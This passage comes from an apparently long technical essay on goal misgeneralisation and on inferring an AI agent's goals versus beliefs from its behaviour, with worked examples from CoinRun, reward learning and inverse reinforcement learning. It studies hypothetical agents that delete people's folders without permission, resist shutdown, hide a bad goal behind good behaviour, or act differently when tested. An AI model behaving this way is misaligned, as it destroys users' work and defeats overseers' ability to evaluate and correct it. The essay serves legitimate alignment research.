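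Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea to any learning system. They call a model capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. A model misgeneralises its goal when, in a new setting, it is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal. This definition excludes an agent that could not have done what its designers wanted.

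In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, it learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and lost reward at one sphere after another. When the researchers kept the expert but turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure of capability. Getting stuck also lowered the score less, since doing nothing or acting randomly usually scores 0 or 1, whereas following the anti-expert scored well below zero.

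Another agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent that trained on episodes of 100 steps, and so had experienced periods without monsters, stopped collecting shields once the monsters were gone.

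A language model provides a less convincing case. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. They describe its goal as questioning the user at least once. But a habit of opening with a question would explain the behavior just as well, and their definition does not distinguish between the two explanations because it does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

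### The split that "capable" already assumes

We can say that the CoinRun agent kept its capabilities and lost its goal only if we count dodging enemies as a capability and reaching the coin as a goal. Langosco and colleagues take this division from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. One function describes how the environment responds to actions, and another describes the reward. The researchers roughly equate capability with understanding the first function and the goal with the second. But the trained network is not guaranteed to have separate parts that correspond to these two parts of its training environment.

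One way to check whether an agent is pursuing any goal is to compare two explanations of the path it took. The first averages the path's probability over agents pursuing many possible reward functions. The second averages it over fixed rules of behaviour, called devices. The policy counts as goal-directed if the path is more probable under the first explanation.

Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid where any square could be the goal. A policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, compared with 0.067 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. So the method can separate a wrong goal from a memorised routine, at least in a world this small. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger worlds, and that it is hard to say in advance which goals are likely.

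Another limitation is that the calculation covers different rewards but has no separate term for what the agent believes, so it counts any purposeful mistake as a wrong goal. For example, someone who walks confidently to a shop's old address, not knowing that the shop has moved, would count as wanting to be at that address.

The forum discussion *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* points out that active inference, a theory on which agents act to make their own predictions come true, does not separate reward from belief at all. Even within reinforcement learning, a single error can seem to involve both. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set themselves targets and estimate whether they can reach them. An agent that wrongly thinks it can reach a target may choose one it should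 have rejected, which looks like a wrong goal, and then fail to reach it, which looks like incompetence. The paper argues that reducing these false estimates reduces both kinds of failure.

### Could a wrong goal be a false belief about reward?

We could also describe the CoinRun agent as wanting reward and falsely believing that reward lies at the right-hand end. Similarly, we could say that the key collector wants reward and believes that keys bring it, and that the sphere agent wants reward and believes that its partner knows the way. We can replace any "wants *X*" with "wants reward and believes that *X* brings it". Because this is always possible, it tells us something only if it leads to a different prediction.

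A mistaken belief should change when evidence contradicts it. The sphere agent could observe the rewards it had received, so it had evidence against its partner after every wrong sphere, yet it kept following. This counts against the mistaken-belief explanation, because an agent that wanted reward and merely trusted its partner should have started exploring. The evidence isn't conclusive, since training with a reliable expert may have left the agent unable to revise its trust.

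The CoinRun agent gives us less evidence for telling a bad goal from a mistaken belief. Its network responds to the current image and has no memory, so reaching the end of a level and finding no coin cannot change what it does next. Only further training would remove its fault, whether we call that fault a goal or a belief.

Its training method did produce an explicit estimate of reward, though. It trains an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high estimates near the end of a level whether or not a coin was there, so it contained something very like the false belief. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor guided by it should have stopped there or come back, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got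 there.

This rules out the possibility that the agent was acting on the critic's false estimate. It doesn't rule out every false belief, because the actor chooses actions without using the critic and might contain its own estimate that places the reward still further to the right.

### What causal confusion explains

We can also examine the redescription by asking how the mistake arose. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies systems that learn by copying an expert. A network trained to drive by copying a human might see both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. It could mistake this effect of braking for its cause and learn to brake when the light is on. That rule would match the training data very well but be useless on the road, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked.

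More information can therefore make a system that learns by copying an expert perform worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving simulation in which some networks also received the car's recent path. These networks predicted the expert's actions better than networks without the path, but when driving, they covered little more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

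We can expose the mistake by switching the light on and off ourselves. The expert's braking does not change, so the light cannot be its cause. The proposed repair trains one network that can base its actions on any chosen subset of its inputs. It then finds the right subset by asking the expert about the situations in which the resulting policies disagree most, or by trying the policies out and comparing their rewards.

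CoinRun fits this pattern. The end of the level and the coin always appeared together, and training tied the agent's behavior to the wrong one. The confusion happened in training, and its result can end up in different parts of a system, so the agent need not have a false belief about what causes reward. In the driving case, the result was a cue for braking and involved no belief about reward, since the network never received any.

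Causal confusion can also give an agent a wrong goal. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies reward functions learned from people's preferences. Irrelevant features, inconsistent preferences and a partial view of the situation all made the learned reward worse. Policies trained on it then scored highly by the learned reward and badly by the true one. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) likewise treats causal confusion as a possible source of wrong goals, and uses CoinRun as its example.

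Causal confusion explains how an agent came to have a fault, much as drunkenness explained the drunk man's belief, but not whether the fault is now a goal, a belief or a habit. A workable rule is to call it a belief if the agent changes course when it meets contrary evidence, and otherwise to leave open whether it is a goal or a habit. The rule can go wrong with an agent that is bad at learning from evidence, but it still helps the investigator judge whether better information is likely to help.

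### What the work of 2025 and 2026 adds

Recent studies mostly examine when training will produce a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual practice of training for the best average score. Suppose that a proxy goal leads to the maximum score of 1 on 99 per cent of levels and 0 on the rest. The average loss is only 0.01, so nearly optimal training may leave the proxy in place. The paper proposes minimising the largest expected regret instead, meaning the shortfall from the best possible score on whichever kind of level is worst for the agent. The same proxy has a maximum regret of 1. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods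 were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find the minimax regret policy.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict which goal an agent will end up with from how it was trained. It covers more than 100 training procedures and tests each resulting agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Little earlier work had studied how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's later behaviour. An investigator who has the training history could use such predictions to decide which row of the table to test first.

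Causal confusion also remains a practical problem. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) trained simulated two-armed robots with six irrelevant cubes always in view, each with a fixed colour and position, and then changed the scene. Its modified method succeeded 82 to 96 per cent of the time. In all of these studies, the researchers added the misleading feature themselves, so they knew what to look for. Someone investigating a coding agent would first have to guess what the misleading feature was.

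### How a belief about means becomes a goal

An agent can also acquire a bad goal from other people's beliefs about means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health even though she likes ice cream. In the second case, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. If it assumes she enjoys vegetables, it will serve her more of them.

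Their numerical example shows how much damage such a mistake can do. An agent moves between three states. In the "common state" it earns 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to the "instrumental goal", which gives a reward of −1. From there it can move to the "terminal goal", which gives a large reward *M*. The agent can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely, but the terminal goal always sends it back to the common state.

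Let *M* be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible.

Now suppose the designers try to encourage progress by replacing the cost at the instrumental goal with a reward of 5, a twentieth of *M*. An agent that always moves on now scores 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal scores more, at 5 per step. Under the true reward, stopping there earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

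| | True reward | Reward with a bonus for the means | Reward learned from people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 5 | 97.1 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Average per step, always moving on | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
| Average per step, staying at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 | 97.1 |

With these numbers, any reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal traps the agent, and that is less than a hundredth of the reward at the terminal goal. The trap depends on the common state being hard to leave. A bonus of a twentieth of *M* traps the agent only if ε is below 1/19, because otherwise the agent can return to the terminal goal often enough for moving on to be worthwhile. More generally, Marklund and colleagues expect trouble where an agent cannot often revisit the states people want but can easily linger in states that merely lead to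 them.

People's beliefs about what will happen next may end up in a learned reward function. Developers often learn a reward function by showing people pairs of short clips of behaviour and asking which they prefer. The usual method assumes that people judge only the reward earned during the clip, but people also consider what is likely to happen afterwards. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of a robot that earns reward only in the top corner of a grid. Under the usual assumption, a person should be indifferent between all clips in which the robot fails to reach the corner, but a real person would prefer the ones in which it gets closer. The method can account for that preference only by putting reward on the squares along the way.

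In the three-state example, someone who knows the best policy would be pleased to see the agent reach the instrumental goal, because the long wait is over and the reward of 100 is one step away. Measured by all future reward relative to the average, reaching the instrumental goal is worth 97.1 more than being in the common state, and reaching the terminal goal is worth only 1.9 more than that. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by this measure, the learned reward equals these values, apart from a constant. Longer clips produce a blend of value and true reward, but a small share of value is enough to do harm. With 95 per cent true reward and 5 per cent value, staying at the instrumental goal still scores 3.9 per step, compared with 1.02 for moving on.

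In a 2018 experiment, an agent learned the game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward function based on people's choices between clips. It had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. An investigator might find no false belief in this agent. The people who compared the clips held the relevant belief, that the top of the ladder is on the way to the key, and it was true.

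An agent can acquire a goal that nobody has when the people whose preferences it learns from hold a false belief. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a person who wants a robot to reach treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, and so prefers clips in which the robot goes left. A learner that knows the grid does not wrap around, and assumes the person knows this too, will conclude that the person wants the robot at the left edge.

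Their remedy is to score each clip by the reward earned in it plus the person's estimate of the reward that will follow, and to learn both the reward and the estimate from the person's choices. The estimate can then account for the preference for going left, so that preference doesn't distort the learned reward. They prove that this method recovers a suitable reward even from people with false beliefs, provided that people's choices between clips follow from what they want in the long run and how they expect things to continue.

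The same mechanism could also explain why an agent avoids being shut down. The standard explanation is instrumental, since an agent cannot achieve most goals once it is off. Marklund and colleagues suggest that if people want an agent to shut down and reward its steps towards doing so, the agent may stay on to keep taking those steps. Convincing an agent that somebody else would finish its work might help if it stays on for the standard reason, but would not help in this case.

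### False beliefs that hide a bad goal

Besides being an innocent explanation of a harmful act, a false belief can make an agent with a bad goal behave well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. The paper calls such a system pseudo-aligned if it appears aligned on the training data but is optimising for something else.

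Some of these systems look aligned for instrumental reasons. A cleaning robot whose goal is to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors well as long as floors are the easiest source of dust, but it will vacuum up the soil when it finds a potted plant. In a second type, the desired result is a side effect. A robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible also leaves them clean, until it can scatter the dust and start again. The paper groups both types under proxy alignment. In a third type, approximate alignment, the system's objective differs from the intended one only because the network cannot represent the intended one exactly.

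Training may leave a wrong objective in place even when the data could distinguish it from the right one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with reward for the light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But a system that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp on will both press as often as they can, so training, which selects systems by their behavior, may keep either one.

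In what the paper calls suboptimality alignment, a system behaves well because of a defect in its reasoning or knowledge. The paper's example is a robot that wants to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans diligently until it learns that the dirt has only moved elsewhere. Even without a false belief, a system might behave well because it knows only a simple, harmless way to achieve its objective, until it has run for long enough to think of a more complicated and harmful one.

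The disk-space example also shows this. Suppose that B, which gives the owner's loss a weight of only 0.1, wrongly believes that owners nearly always agree, so that asking has a 0.95 chance of getting the job finished. Asking is then worth 0.95 to B and deleting is worth 0.805, so B asks. After enough refusals, B's estimate falls to the true figure of 0.6, and it starts deleting folders without permission. Correcting the false belief, which made A safer, makes B more dangerous. Someone who assessed B before the refusals would have seen it always ask first.

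## What observed behaviour leaves undecided

A longer record would have shown that B gave little weight to the owner's loss, because B began deleting folders after enough refusals. But even a complete record of what an agent does in every situation leaves some uncertainty. How much remains depends on whether the observer already knows the agent's beliefs, its goal, or neither.

### Inferring the goal when the beliefs are correct

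Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the agent acts optimally and work out every reward function that would make its policy optimal. There are many such functions, a problem they call degeneracy.

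A reward of 0 for everything is always consistent with the observed behaviour, because any policy is optimal for an agent that cares about nothing. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why no algorithm can reliably tell such an agent from one with a goal. An indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like an agent with a goal, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would misjudge the second agent.

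Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. Other methods use different principles, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Each principle picks out a single reward function, but we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which principle to use.

A small example shows how different the candidates can be. An agent is in a room with a coin, a key and a locked door. It can take the coin, worth 5, and leave. Or it can pick up the key, which earns nothing, and on the next step either open the door to a treasure worth 10 or leave with the key and earn nothing. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ = 0.9, so the treasure is worth 9 at the start, and a far-sighted agent takes the key.

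Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to change such rewards without changing which policies are best. We give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is 0 once the episode is over. We then replace the reward *R* for moving from *s* to *s*′ with

*R*′ = *R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Let the potential be 5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key now earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and opening the door earns 10 + 0 − 5 = 5. The whole plan is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before. The potential adds reward when the agent picks up the key and removes it when the agent uses the key or leaves with it. Along any complete path, all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state, so every plan from the same start gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of plans does not change.

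This method of changing rewards is called potential shaping. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour cannot tell whether the agent's reward for the key is 0 or 4.5. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), potential shaping is the only additive change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies no matter how the environment responds to actions.

The most revealing potential is the optimal value function, which gives the most reward an agent can expect from each state onward. Here it is 9 at the start, 10 while the agent holds the key and 0 at the end.

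| Step | Original reward | Potential of 5 for holding the key | Potential equal to the optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin and leave | 5 | 5 | −4 |
| Pick up the key | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Open the door | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Leave with the key | 0 | −5 | −10 |

In the last column, every optimal step earns 0 and every other step earns less. These rewards already contain the results of planning ahead, so an agent can act optimally by looking only at its next reward. It takes the key because that earns 0 rather than −4, and opens the door because that earns 0 rather than −10. This short-sighted agent prefers the key to the coin for its own sake. A far-sighted agent with the original rewards wants the key only as a means to the treasure, but it takes exactly the same steps.

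Now suppose somebody bricks up the door before the agent chooses, and the agent knows this. The far-sighted agent takes the coin, since the key is now useless. The short-sighted agent still compares 0 with −4 and takes the key. The keys-and-chests agent similarly collected keys it could not use. While keys were scarce, nobody could have told whether it wanted them for their own sake.

The useless choice comes from combining shaped rewards with a planner that doesn't look ahead. A far-sighted agent with the rewards in the last column would also take the coin once the door was gone, because picking up the key and then leaving would be worth 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9, which is worse than −4.

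Watching an agent learn also may not reveal whether it has a bad goal or a mistaken belief. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with different estimates of how much reward each action will bring. If the starting estimates match the potential function used to compute the shaping rewards, the two learners make the same updates throughout, and for a broad category of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. The extra reward resembles a desire for the key, whereas the high starting estimate resembles a belief that the key leads to something good.

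### How much of the reward stays open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what the observer cannot learn even from unlimited data. It calls a reward function partially identifiable when the data can only narrow it down to a set of candidates. If the agent always acts optimally, the observer learns only which actions are best. In the room with the key, the coin must be worth less than 9, but it could be worth 8.9 or −100.

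An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its preferences. Boltzmann rationality, a standard model, makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × value), so mistakes that lose more value are rarer. With β equal to 1, such an agent takes the coin in about 1.8 per cent of runs if the coin is worth 5, and in about 27 per cent if it is worth 8, so the frequency of its mistakes shows how much it prefers the key.

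Even so, Skalse and colleagues prove that the full policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent determines its reward function only up to potential shaping and *S*′-redistribution. *S*′-redistribution changes how an action's reward is spread over its possible outcomes without changing the average over those outcomes, and only that average affects the policy.

The folder example shows why that matters. Suppose that one folder in twenty really does hold the only copy of somebody's work, and that the agent knows this. Three agents might feel quite differently about deleting a folder, apart from the 0.9 chance of finishing the job:

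| What the agent cares about | Reward if the only copy is lost | Reward if another copy exists | Average when 5% are only copies | Average at 6% | Average at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's loss | −2 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −2 |
| Deleting as such | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.1 |
| Destroying people's work | 17 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.08 | 17 |

When the agents think there is a 5 per cent chance that a folder holds the only copy, deleting it is worth 0.80 to all three, so they all prefer deleting to asking. If they are Boltzmann-rational, they also make mistakes equally often. We therefore could not tell from even a perfect record of how an agent treats such folders which of the three it is. When the agents know that the folder holds the only copy, deleting is worth −1.1 to the one that cares about the owner, 0.8 to the one that mildly dislikes deleting, and 17.9 to the one that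 enjoys destruction.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this ambiguity does no harm if the agent is Boltzmann-rational and we use the inferred reward in the environment it came from, because every reward function that fits the agent's behaviour there ranks all policies in the same order. This no longer holds if the environment responds differently to actions or the discount γ changes. They measure the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and two that fit equally well in the old environment can differ by 1 in the new one, however small the change.

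That result describes the worst case. In the last row of the table, a rise from 5 to 6 per cent moves the average only from −0.10 to 0.08. With rewards of 1,898 and −100, the same rise would move it from −0.10 to almost 20. Nobody would expect an agent to have such rewards, but its behaviour at 5 per cent does not rule them out. Skalse and colleagues note that their version of the result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome. We can hardly drop that feature here, because an agent that cares about the owner's loss cares about an outcome.

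An investigator usually has an incident log rather than the agent's full policy. The log records a trajectory, which is a sequence of situations and actions. A Boltzmann-rational agent eventually tries every action, so unlimited trajectories would reveal its policy in every situation it can reach. An optimal agent may avoid some situations forever, and Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards there can vary greatly without changing the agent's trajectories. For example, an agent that always asks before deleting never shows what it would do after deleting something by accident.

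### Assuming the wrong planner

All these inferences assume a planner, such as perfect optimisation or Boltzmann rationality. Skalse and Abate also examine what happens when that assumption is false. Under the Boltzmann model, a wrong value of β only makes all the inferred rewards too large or too small. The model also recovers the right optimal policies for any agent that sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often. By their standard, a method that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any error in the planner.

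With any of the usual models, if the observer is slightly wrong about γ or about how the environment responds to actions, the inferred reward can be 0.5 or more from the true one on the same scale of 0 to 1. Skalse and Abate also find that a tiny error in the observed policy can produce a large error in the inferred reward. They give this result less weight because their proof relies on reward functions very close to zero, which they consider unlikely.

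Their result about the environment applies to false beliefs, because an agent with a false means-end belief plans for an environment that differs from the real one. An observer who assumes that the agent's beliefs are true therefore uses the wrong environment to interpret its choices. For example, A's deletion shows only that *p* × *h* is below 0.3. An observer who thinks that A knew what the folder held will set *p* to 1 and conclude that *h* is below 0.3, when *h* is actually 2. With A's actual *p* of 0.05, *h* could be anything below 6.

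### Inferring the beliefs when the goal is known

Suppose the observer knows the agent's goal and has to infer its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues study this problem using the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The outcome *Y* is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and the AI's goal is to maximise the average *Y*. Another variable, *Z*, records which of two states the patient's blood pressure is in. The AI is what they call "grounded", so its beliefs about how each treatment affects ordinary patients are exactly right.

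The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a drug that sets *Z* to 1, and wants to know which treatment the AI will think best for them. Bellot and colleagues give two models of the world that the AI might have learned. Both contain five equally common types of patient. Each pair in the table gives the outcome with treatment 0, then with treatment 1.

| Patient type | *Z* without the drug | Outcomes without the drug | Outcomes with *Z* set to 1, first model | Outcomes with *Z* set to 1, second model |
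|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the drug, the models agree about every patient, and treatment 1 is better on average. With the drug, treatment 1 does better in the first model (0.8 to 0.2), but treatment 0 does better in the second (0.8 to 0.4). The models disagree only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose *Z* is normally 0, because the data never show how these patients fare when *Z* is 1. An AI would have the same goal and an equally good record with ordinary patients whichever model it had.

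The data do limit what the AI can believe. It knows how patients whose *Z* is normally 1 respond, and they make up 40 per cent of the total. All of them do well with treatment 1, and half of them, or 20 per cent of all patients, do well with treatment 0. The other 60 per cent could respond in any way. So treatment 1 must score at least 0.4, and treatment 0 can score at most 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The gap, treatment 1's score minus treatment 0's, could therefore be as low as −0.4, as it is in the second model. By the same reasoning, treatment 0 scores at least 0.2 and treatment 1 at most 1, so the reverse gap, treatment 0's score minus treatment 1's, could be as low as −0.8.

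Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this test. An observer can rule out a decision if some other decision beats it in every model that fits the data, which requires a worst-case gap above 0. Both gaps are negative here, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. Ruling out a decision is easier when the new circumstance was already common. If 90 per cent of ordinary patients had a *Z* of 1, and treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, treatment 1 would score at least 0.90 and treatment 0 at most 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

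Theorem 2 covers an AI that is also grounded in other environments, such as ones where experimenters have fixed some of the relevant variables. The observer can use the tightest limit that any of these environments provides, which narrows the range of possible beliefs. Theorem 3 covers an AI that learns that something about *Z* has changed but not what. The gap can then be as low as −1 for any pair of decisions, and past behaviour rules nothing out. Deployed agents may often be in this situation. A coding agent that reads "this server is configured differently" knows that its old beliefs may be wrong, but an observer can't tell what it will believe instead.

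These limits assume that the AI's beliefs match the observed frequencies exactly. If its beliefs can differ from those frequencies by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the worst gaps fall from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88.

Bellot and colleagues also ask what an observer can learn about an agent's beliefs about harm. They count a decision as harming someone if that person would otherwise have been better off. In the table, ordinary patients of type 3 do well with treatment 0 and badly with treatment 1, so choosing treatment 1 harms one patient in five. Suppose instead that one of the three types with a *Z* of 0 did well with either treatment, and the other two did well with neither. The averages would be the same, but treatment 1 would harm nobody. No patient receives both treatments, so the outcomes cannot show which description is true, and the AI's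 choices cannot show which one it believes. Behaviour therefore gives only a range for this belief, which is the one we most want to know when we ask whether an agent expected to do harm.

### When the known goal is only a proxy

So far, the observer has known that the AI's goal is to maximise average *Y*. But a learned agent may have a proxy goal instead. The medical AI might have learned a different measure of health, *Y*\*, which usually agrees with the biomarker *Y* that doctors measure. Suppose the observer knows only that at least 90 per cent of patients who do well by *Y* also do well by *Y*\*.

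Treatment 1 is now certain to satisfy the proxy for only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of patients. Treatment 0 might satisfy it for everybody, since the AI may count patients as healthy even when the biomarker indicates they are not. The worst gap for treatment 1 is therefore 0.36 − 1 = −0.64 instead of −0.4. For treatment 0, it is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82 instead of −0.8. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to *Y*, both gaps fall to −1 and the behaviour gives no information about what the AI will prefer.

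Uncertainty about the goal thus adds to uncertainty about beliefs. The figures are still better than −1 because the observer could assume a fairly close link between proxy and biomarker. The observer has to base that assumption on something other than the AI's choices, perhaps on its training.

### Inferring both at once

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows neither the agent's reward function nor its planner. Since they count false beliefs as part of the planner, this observer could explain a harmful act by a bad goal, a false belief or an error in choosing how to act on them. But they assume the observer fully knows both how the environment works and what the agent's policy is in every situation.

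They prove that any policy fits any reward function whatever. The proof takes one step. For any policy we like, we can define a planner that ignores the reward function it receives and always returns that policy. This planner, paired with any reward function, produces the observed behaviour. It looks like a trick, but other pairs use planners that do respond to rewards. All of the following fit A's policy:

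| Account of A | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Considerate and misinformed | 1 for finishing, −2 for the loss | Picks the highest expected value, given A's beliefs |
| Malicious and always wrong | −1 for finishing, 2 for the loss | Picks the lowest expected value, given A's beliefs |
| Fully rational | 1 for doing whatever A does in that situation, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
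| Perverse | −1 for doing whatever A does in that situation, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Always returns A's policy |

The malicious agent's reward favours failing at its job and destroying the owner's work, but its planner always picks the option with the lowest expected reward. While it believes another copy probably exists, deleting is worth −0.80 and asking is worth −0.60, so it deletes. Once it learns that no other copy exists, deleting is worth −0.9 + 2 = 1.1, so it asks. It behaves exactly as A does in these and all other cases, because reversing both the reward and the planner cancels out.

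In the room with the key, we could tell the short-sighted agent from the far-sighted one when the door disappeared, but only because we had given the short-sighted agent a fixed preference for the key over the coin. If its reward can depend on whether there is a door, it can prefer the key when there is a door and the coin when there isn't, and it will then always act like the far-sighted agent. In the same way, we can describe any agent as perfectly rational if we are willing to say that it wants to do whatever it does.

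These accounts may seem to fail because they are contrived, and scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not help. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Running a planner on its reward function gives the policy. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it.
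2. A short program can turn a policy into the fully rational, perverse or indifferent account. These accounts are therefore hardly more complex than the policy, and close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner takes very little extra code. The malicious account is therefore about as simple as the considerate one.

They also conjecture that any account of a person that we would find reasonable is more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each of the person's biases is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include that difference. If the conjecture is true, an observer who favours simplicity will prefer the wrong accounts.

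Acting on the inferred goal is risky. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the assistant's shortfall at least half the worst possible.

### What the proof takes for granted

One reply is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and we could design a language in which the intended account takes a single symbol and every other account is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But if we choose a language because it favours the intended account, we have already decided which account to favour.

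Their conjecture is also open to doubt, because they support it only with informal arguments. It depends on human biases being complex, and a trained agent might have a simpler planner than a person. If so, the intended account of the agent might be as simple as the contrived ones. The observer still could not choose between them, and the argument about the malicious account does not depend on the conjecture.

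A more practical objection is that people work out each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. When a colleague walks into a glass door, nobody thinks he wanted to hit it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they cannot have learned these from observation alone. This seems right, but it makes the result less alarming. Investigators can rely on assumptions as long as they state them and have some reason to think they hold for the agent in question, since people's assumptions about one another may not hold for a coding agent.

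Skalse and Abate also note that the proof concerns an observer who learns the reward and the planner together from a single stream of data. If the observer had other data in which the agent's goal was already known, they could learn from it how the agent plans, then apply the result elsewhere. Skalse and Abate add that an earlier attempt to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps met serious practical difficulties. The method also assumes that the agent plans in the same way in both sets of data. With suitable assumptions of this kind, an observer can learn much more from behaviour about both goals and beliefs.

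### What more observation can remove

More observation would remove a good deal of the uncertainty in these examples. We could brick up the door, tell the agent that the folder is the only copy, or treat a few patients who take the second drug. Each change would show what the agent does in a situation missing from the earlier record, and so help us tell A from B. However, some situations are too dangerous to try, and an agent may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

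Other uncertainty would remain even if we knew the whole policy. Some of it is harmless, such as not knowing the scale of the rewards. Potential shaping also doesn't change how a far-sighted agent behaves if it keeps the same discount factor γ, so an investigator doesn't need to know whether the agent's reward for the key is 0 or 4.5.

Uncertainty about the planner can keep us from identifying an agent's goal. C's planner leaves out the owner's loss. Another agent could have the same beliefs and a sound planner but give the loss no weight. Both would delete whenever deleting offers the better chance of finishing. If nothing we can show or tell C makes its planner count the loss, the two agents will behave identically in every situation.

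The two agents would still need different repairs. The indifferent agent would need to give the loss more weight, and C would need a sound planner. Developers who had only the behavioural record would have to guess which repair to try, and they would get their first evidence about which fault the agent had from how it behaved afterwards.

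## Assumptions that let behaviour reveal both goals and beliefs

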